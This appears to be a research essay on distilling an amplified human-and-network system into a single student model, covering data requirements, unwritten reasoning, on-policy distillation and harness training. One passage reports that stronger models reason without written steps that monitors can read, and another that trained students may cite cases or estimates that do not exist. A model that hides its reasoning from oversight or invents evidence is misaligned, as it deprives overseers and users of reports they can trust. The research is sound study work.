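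These results largely reconcile LIMA with the studies of larger datasets. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores rose as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. On maths and reasoning, a handful of examples mostly changed the model's style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. The same network may need very little information to reach a modest score on a task and a great deal more to reach a high one.

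The number of examples needed to supply that information also depends on the type of answer. A verdict between two transit designs carries at most one bit, so matching the information in the 545-byte program would take 4,358 verdicts, but only about 1,100 tokens of written reasoning at four bits a token. A student that sees only verdicts might need thousands of examples even if it is missing very little information.

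### What an amplified example adds

In the tram example, the student can probably give the subanswers already, but the person's decision that the risk was too great for the city may be new to it, and so may reaching the verdict in one call. Networks that could do a long multiplication by writing out the steps often couldn't do it without them. Yet Llama-2-70B-chat learned to join the last letters of words without writing out steps from only 200 questions. The same kind of training can therefore mostly elicit what a network already knows on one task and mostly teach it something new on another.

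A developer could get some idea of what the student can already answer by asking it each main question several times before distillation. If it gives the team's answer fairly often, training probably has to do little more than make that answer reliable. The developer needs questions with many possible answers, such as how many passengers there are each day, because a student choosing between two designs would be right half the time by guessing.

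If the student rarely gives the team's answer, it may learn more slowly at first. In experiments with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) found that examples to which a model already assigned high probability gave faster and steadier early gains. Unlikely examples became more useful for larger models given enough training. Unfamiliar answers could therefore be worth using with a large student, and some of the extra training they require could come from repeated passes over existing amplified examples instead of new ones.

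*LoRi* (2026) gives the most encouraging figure for learning to reason without writing out the steps. It trains a student to replace a long chain of thought with a few internal steps. Accuracy levelled off after about 128 examples for every model size tested, possibly because the student needs only a simple underlying structure from the chain, much less than the full text. But the student did best with five internal steps, and a student that has to answer in one step has less computation to work with.

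Li and colleagues also trained a student on DeepSeek-R1's final answers without the reasoning. Its GPQA score rose from 29.0% to 34.0%, while a student trained on both the reasoning and the answers scored 37.6%. So the answers alone provided more than half the improvement. The answer-only student's replies averaged about 320 tokens, 1/27 the length of the other student's, but still long enough to include some working.

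### Whether stronger base models make the step easier

Better pretraining seems to improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at this kind of reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Some changes to the architecture also helped. The researchers were worried about safety, because nobody can monitor reasoning that a model never writes, but distillation trains for the same ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence of the correlation between lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

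Pretraining has recently improved quickly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes later training as mostly eliciting abilities that pretraining has already produced. He reports a log perplexity on OpenAI's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47% across the three models.

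Pretraining doesn't account for all the progress, though. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, mostly through later training and long written reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much models can reason without a chain of thought, based on how long people take to answer the same questions. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

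GPT-6 Astra then went far beyond the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the tests. At the earlier rate, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years. But the improvement can't all be credited to better pretraining, because Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same layers several times and so does more steps in one call.

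If a model can already answer a 20-minute question in one call, a developer may be able to skip the early rounds of distillation. Skipping them could save more than lowering N in each round. It is harder to tell whether N also falls, because the time-horizon studies measure what models can do, not how many examples they need to learn more.

The NaturalThoughts experiments are closer to a test of N. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 5.4 points on GPQA and 9.7 on MATH. The same increase raised a 70-billion-parameter model's scores by only 4.1 and 2.2 points, so the small set brought the stronger model closer to its score with the large set. Both models wrote out their reasoning, so the result may not apply to answering in one step.

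### Skills that take a lot of data even after pretraining

Patel objects that companies still buy enormous amounts of expert data for models that have finished pretraining. This is a serious objection for anyone relying on small sets. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he explains that reinforcement learning reinforces correct attempts, so the model has to have some chance of producing one. Where it has almost none, experts have to demonstrate the skill first. He mentions job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic merger reports.

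Amplification can solve part of this problem. Suppose a student gets a five-part question right 1% of the time when asked directly, but gets each part right 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent and the parts are combined correctly, the team gets the whole question right 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. The team can then supply correct examples that the student would almost never produce alone, and no expert has to write them. This doesn't help if the student can't do the parts either, or if nobody knows how to split the question.

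The objection is stronger for reliability. A student that is right 72% of the time, like Olmo3-32B with its 545-byte program, would get all five parts right in only 19% of cases. At 95% per part, it would do so in 77%. Amplification therefore needs students much more accurate than a little eliciting may produce, and the last gains in accuracy tend to take the most data. Companies selling models for office work need similarly accurate models, which may explain part of what they spend on experts.

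### Whether N rises from round to round

Early rounds may cover questions that people have often discussed in print, such as whether trams cost more than buses. Later rounds might cover how a region should change its transport, housing and taxes together over thirty years. Pretraining text probably contains far fewer good answers to questions like these, so N could rise just as the examples become harder to produce.

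*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) offers a way to describe this. It uses a formula for the loss after fine-tuning, fitted with a model of 2.8 billion parameters:

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. The constants A, α and β have different values from those in the Python formula. G is the transfer gap, the part of the difference between the pretraining text and the new task that more pretraining can't remove. With unlimited pretraining, the fine-tuning data needed to reach a given loss is proportional to G^(1/β). If β were 0.25, doubling the gap would multiply the data needed by 16. If G grows in later rounds, a steady move away from familiar questions could make N rise very fast.

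But each round also prepares the student for the next one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. Afterwards, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely changed its score. If a round of distillation has a similar effect, the next student could need fewer examples. The comparison favours this idea, because the post-training data included material for the same test, while each new round of amplification brings harder questions.

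The curriculum experiments with multiplication and counters are weak evidence that N is stable. They used the same number of examples at every stage, and the networks could still learn to do without the last steps. But each stage added the same kind of arithmetic, which is much more regular than moving from a tram line to a regional plan.

Long training could also make a student harder to teach. Hernandez and colleagues found that, given more than 100 million characters of Python, their smallest networks (1 million parameters) learned it better from scratch than after pretraining. They saw this effect, which they call ossification, only in small networks with plenty of data, and thought large ones might behave differently. A developer who restarts each round from the original pretrained model would keep ossification from building up, but would also lose some of the preparation from earlier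 rounds.

None of these experiments measures N over successive rounds of amplification, and the total depends heavily on which way it moves. Suppose there are six rounds, the first needs 10,000 examples, and each example costs $100:

| Change in N each round | Examples in the last round | Total examples | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | about 310 | about 19,700 | about $2 million |
| Stays the same | 10,000 | 60,000 | $6 million |
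| Doubles | 320,000 | 630,000 | $63 million |

If N doubles each round, the last round accounts for just over half the total, so a developer could spend little on the early rounds and still find the last one too expensive.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest training on 1% and 10% of the existing data as an inexpensive way to decide whether to collect more. In each round, a developer could train students on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 amplified examples and record how many they need to come within, say, two percentage points of the team's accuracy on new questions. Comparing the first two or three rounds would give an early warning if N was rising. This would require some extra training but no extra calls to the amplified system.

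## Having the amplified system mark the student's own attempts

A student can also learn more from each amplified example through on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores every token of the student's own attempts instead of giving it a finished answer to copy. Training this way on a single maths question has produced most of the improvement that 17,000 questions produced, but the teacher had to score thousands of attempts at that question. The teacher was also an ordinary network, whereas an amplified system produces answers rather than token scores. A copy of the network that has read the system's transcript could do the scoring, but the evidence is mixed on whether students learn from what such a copy reads.

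### Scoring one attempt

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use the method. Training repeats three steps:

1. The student writes an attempt at a question.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and works out, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the same token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

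The usual measure of the difference between them is the reverse KL divergence. At each position, it is

Σ p_S(v) × log(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, and p_S and p_T are the probabilities the student and the teacher give it. It is zero when the two agree completely. It is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability, while copying a teacher's answers amounts to weighting by the teacher's. Many developers estimate it from the one token y that the student wrote, as log p_S(y) − log p_T(y).

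Suppose the teacher favours the bus lanes and the student writes "The tram wins", with each word a single token:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log p_S − log p_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| tram | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.30 |
| wins | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.12 |

Training makes "tram" much less likely after "The", and "wins" slightly more likely after "The tram". "Wins" gets no penalty, although it completes a wrong verdict, because almost any writer who had got as far as "The tram" would continue that way. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, shows the same thing in a real attempt. The student was asked about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer was zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the phrases that began the arithmetic,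 but not the wrong final answer.

A student that copies finished answers also gets a signal at every token, but only in texts the teacher wrote. If it later begins an answer with "The tram", it has had no practice continuing from there, and one early mistake can lead to more. Reinforcement learning with a single reward per attempt uses the student's own texts, but a reward of 0 for "The tram wins" doesn't show which word was the mistake. The same would be true of a 5,000-word attempt.

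Scoring an attempt is also faster than generating an answer of the same length, because the teacher processes the whole attempt in one forward pass. The teacher can score unfinished attempts too.

### The savings Thinking Machines Lab measured

Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base to copy 400,000 worked solutions, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 questions with four attempts at each, then raised its score to 70%.

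The company extended the trend from the first stage and estimated that copying alone would take about 2 million solutions to reach 70%. On-policy distillation needed about a ninth of the computing required to copy the solutions beyond the first 400,000, or a thirtieth if the teacher's computing to write them is included. This comparison depends on the trend continuing. It also leaves out the first stage, where producing and copying the 400,000 solutions took about seven times as much computing as the on-policy stage. In a round of amplification, the first stage could require more computing than anyone has available.

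The company also compared the method directly with reinforcement learning. It trained the base model for 70 updates with a reward for correct answers, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 updates. This shows how fast a student can learn what a teacher already does well, but training the teacher still took 70 updates.

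In another test, the company trained the base model on one randomly chosen question, about the limit of an expression with cube roots. The student wrote 5,120 attempts at it over 20 updates, and its AIME score came close to the teacher's.

### One question instead of 17,000

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, studied this effect in much more detail. Their main student was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was a version of the same model after further reinforcement learning. Each update used 64 attempts, all at the same question in one run and at questions from a set of about 17,000 in the other. The scores are averages over three maths tests:

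| Updates | Attempts scored | One question | Full set | Share of the full set's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59.1% | 59.1% | – |
| 300 | 19,200 | 68.5% | 69.8% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 68.4% | 72.1% | 72% |

The student trained on one question had stopped improving by update 300, while the other student kept learning. The 87% also depends on how the teacher scores. It comes from runs in which the researchers compared the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. When they compared only the token the student wrote, training on one question gave about two-thirds of the full gain.

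To explain why the student learns so much from one question, Fu and colleagues counted states. A state is the question plus everything the student has written up to some point, so an attempt of 5,000 tokens passes through 5,000 states, and the teacher gives a separate lesson at each. The researchers recorded the teacher's internal activity at states from the full run and sorted those states into 200 clusters by similarity. State coverage is the share of these clusters that another run reaches. Coverage was 71.5% with one question, 79.8% with four and 98.9% with sixteen. With sixteen questions, the student also did as well as with the full set. Sixteen similar questions gave lower coverage and lower accuracy than sixteen varied ones.

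Coverage is a rough measure. A run gets credit for a cluster after a single visit, and with 500 smaller clusters the figure for one question drops to 56%, but the order stays the same. The effect also appears outside maths. Single questions closed 64% to 73% of the gap between student and teacher in coding, following instructions and using tools.

The choice of question hardly mattered. A question that the student never solved in 300 updates worked about as well as one it nearly always solved. Ordinary chat messages, about 0.2% of which involved maths, worked nearly as well as the maths questions. So did a prompt that contained no question and just started the student reasoning. The student was evidently learning the teacher's general way of reasoning, which is stored in the teacher's weights and affects its scores on almost any text.

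### Why an amplified system can't do this directly

Training on a few questions can still require many scores. By update 300, the teacher had scored 19,200 attempts at one question. This is practical when each score takes one forward pass, but if each attempt needed its own amplified run at $100, scoring them all would cost about $1.9 million.

An amplified system also doesn't produce token probabilities. After a day's work on the transit question, the person and the networks can report that the bus lanes are better, but not that they would have written "tram" as the second word with a probability of 5%. A developer could estimate that probability by running the whole system repeatedly and counting how often "tram" came second, but telling 5% from 10% would take a hundred runs or more for every token.

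The team could instead give each attempt an overall mark, but that would be the single reward again, and someone would have to produce it for every attempt.

### Showing the transcript to a copy of the network

The likely way round is to run the amplified system once per question and let a network do the scoring:

1. The team answers the question, and the developer saves the transcript.
2. The student, which sees only the question, writes several attempts.
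3. A copy of the network reads the question, the transcript and an attempt, and gives a probability for each token of the attempt.
4. Training moves the student towards those probabilities.

The copy needn't be more capable than the student, because its advantage is that it has the transcript. The transcript states that the city can't afford an overrun, so the copy should assign a low probability to "tram" as the second word.

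With 1,000 questions at $100 each, the transcripts cost $100,000. If the student makes 20 attempts at each question and scoring each attempt costs one cent of computing, scoring adds $200 to the total. Paying the team to judge all 20,000 attempts would cost $2 million.

Two methods from 2026 work like this, but the copy reads something simpler than an amplified transcript. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), it reads a correct solution to each maths problem. Qwen3-8B rose from 61.8% to 64.8% on average over three competitions, at its best point in training, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 37.1% to 43.4%. Reinforcement learning reached 64.0% and 37.7% with eight attempts per problem of up to 16,000 tokens each, while the self-distilled student wrote one attempt of 1,024 tokens.

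The results depended on how the copy's scores were used to train the student. In one test with the small model, weighting tokens by the teacher's probability raised the score from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 updates, while reverse KL raised it only to 37.5%, possibly because reverse KL mostly corrects what the student already writes. If the student almost never mentions bus lanes, lowering the probability of "tram" may not make it start mentioning them.

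In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave the copy general advice instead of solutions. For maths and two text-based puzzle games, the advice was a list of lessons a model had drawn from its own earlier attempts. For medical questions, it was a set of instructions. Training took 50 updates with 128 examples each.

| Task and model | No advice | Advice in the prompt | Copying answers written with the advice | On-policy |
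|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake (a game), Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban (a game), Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |

The trained students did better without the advice than the original models did with it. But copying also produced most of the improvement, so on-policy scoring added only modestly to it for these tasks. The advice was also the same for every question in a task, and a student can completely absorb one list of puzzle tips, whereas each amplified transcript is about a different city.

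That difference also limits how far the one-question experiments apply to amplification. The teacher in those experiments had its extra skill in its weights and could use it on any text. A copy that reads one transcript gains only the team's findings on one question, so the student can't learn from 10,000 attempts at that question how the team would decide another.

On-policy scoring is also more useful when the student writes a page of reasons than when it gives a one-word verdict, which has only one token to score. In Hex, the search's distribution over moves showed which other moves were nearly as good as the best one. But a copy that has just read "choose the bus lanes" will give "bus" a probability close to 1, even if the person found the decision very difficult.

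### Whether the copy uses what it reads

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiments with correct solutions and changed what the copy read. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer more directly. In the original method the copy was in the long-reasoning mode and the student in the direct one, so the copy had a second advantage besides the solution. For Qwen3-8B, the averages over three maths competitions were:

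| What the copy read | Student tested with long reasoning | Student tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| The correct solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| A solution to a different problem | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| No solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |

Letting the copy read the correct solution worked no better than letting it read an irrelevant one, and in the last column it worked much worse than giving it no solution. When the copy was also in the direct mode, the student stayed at about 20% in that column regardless of what the copy had read. Most of the gain in that column came from students learning to reason at length in the direct mode, which is supposed to skip such reasoning.

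In a related method, the copy reads a successful attempt and any error messages. This method raised Qwen3-8B's score by 23 points on the tests used in training, but lowered it by 2.5 points on new programming problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the new problems by 3.7 points.

This is a problem for amplification, since the transcript is the only thing the developer has paid for, though it may not be decisive. A model that is good at competition maths can often tell whether the next line of a proof is sensible without seeing the solution, but it can't tell from the question alone whether a particular city can afford an overrun. A transcript should therefore change the scores more in the city's case. A developer can check this before buying many transcripts by scoring the same attempts with the right transcript, with another city's transcript and with no transcript. If the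 three sets of scores are nearly the same, the student can't be learning much from the team.

### Absorbing a procedure with several calls

*Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) came closest to testing the idea on amplification. A harness is a program that organizes several calls to a model. In the paper's maths harness, one call wrote a plan and a second call followed it to solve the problem. During training, a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B read the plan and scored the student's attempts. The paper's other harness drafted a classification using similar past cases, then looked up cases for and against the draft.

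| Task | Model alone | With the harness | Reinforcement learning | Trained on the harness, used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (F1 score) | 55.3 | 60.2 | 62.4 | 69.5 |
| Types of chemical reaction (accuracy) | 30.1% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 90.8% |

In maths, the trained model solved 69.5% of problems within eight attempts. Reinforcement learning reached 66.6%, and a version where the copy read the solution directly reached 66.7%. Reading a plan therefore seemed to help more than reading the solution, though by less than three percentage points. The planning call had access to the correct solution during training, and the classification harness could look up labelled cases, but an amplified system working on an open question would have no answer key.

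Zhao, Ma and Zhang expect a student to absorb a harness fully if it only reorganizes what the model could work out from the question. If the harness also looks things up, the student can learn the form of the reasoning but not the material the harness finds. Late in training, for example, 97.5% of sampled answers from the legal model cited a similar past case, although it no longer had any cases to look up. It may have remembered some from pretraining, but it could also have been making them up. A transit student could learn to write "the bus lanes would carry 45,000 passengers a day" for a city where nobody has made an estimate, because the copy that scored its attempts always had an estimate.

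Apparently no one has published a test in which a student learns to give the final answer of a real decomposition tree in one call. Adhinarta and colleagues didn't test harnesses either. Two related projects keep the separate calls. *MAS-OPD* (2026) has a teacher score the tokens of each agent in a team, which makes the agents better at their roles, but they still work as a team. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a much larger model's recursive runs, but only to manage the top level, and the trained model still calls a model for the parts.

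### Poorly matched teachers and long attempts

On-policy distillation can fail even when the teacher scores higher than the student. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher has to offer something beyond what the student has already seen in training. A copy of the student acting as the teacher should easily meet the first condition, but it meets the second only if the transcript contains something new and the copy uses it.

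Long attempts are also a problem. The further a student goes wrong, the less its text resembles anything the teacher would have written, and the teacher's scores may become unreliable. Zhao, Xie and colleagues found no consistent benefit from scoring 4,096 tokens of each attempt instead of 1,024, perhaps because the later tokens follow predictably from the earlier ones. In the harness experiments, students whose copy was given the full solution began to write much shorter reasoning after about 40 updates, and their scores fell. A copy that has the solution has little use for words like "wait" or "perhaps", but a student without it may need them to catch its own mistakes.

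### When the context comes back

A student trained this way can do worse when given the transcript again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, trained students to do without instructions, game hints or general maths advice, then put the same text back in the prompt. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups, and students got questions wrong that they had just answered correctly. Zhao, Ma and Zhang found that putting one of their harnesses back lowered the chemistry score from 90.8% to 83.6%.

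For a finished product, the developer can leave the context out, but in iterated amplification the student may later have to read and combine other copies' answers. If it has become worse at using what is in its prompt, the team of copies gets worse too. The experiments only brought back text the student had already absorbed, so new transcripts may do less harm.

Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by also training the student to answer the same way with the context as without it. Students then overturned fewer of their correct answers in 12 of the 14 set-ups, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. This training could backfire in amplification if the student learned to ignore transcripts in general, since a good transcript is supposed to change its answer. It might be safer to keep the old network for combining answers and scoring attempts, and to use the new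 student only for subquestions.

### Storing the teacher's scores

In standard on-policy distillation, the teacher has to run throughout training because the student keeps writing new attempts. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) looked at computing the teacher's probabilities once, on a fixed set of texts, and reusing them, but the simple version doesn't reliably match the standard method. Fu and colleagues trained a student on the same 64 attempts at one question throughout. The student improved steadily for about 200 updates before it stopped improving, so even a fixed set of attempts can be useful for a long time. More variety helped, with 64 different attempts giving better results than 16, and 16 better than 4.

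In tasks with many turns, a developer can also store the teacher's complete runs and have the student take over partway through. The student acts only at selected steps and gets a score for each, without repeating the earlier searches or calculations. Starting mostly from early steps keeps the student close to situations the teacher handled well.

Reusing stored transcripts saves much more on amplification than reusing stored scores. In the example with 1,000 questions, the transcripts cost $100,000 and all the scoring cost $200. A developer can therefore afford to let the student write new attempts throughout the round and have the copy score each one against the same transcripts.
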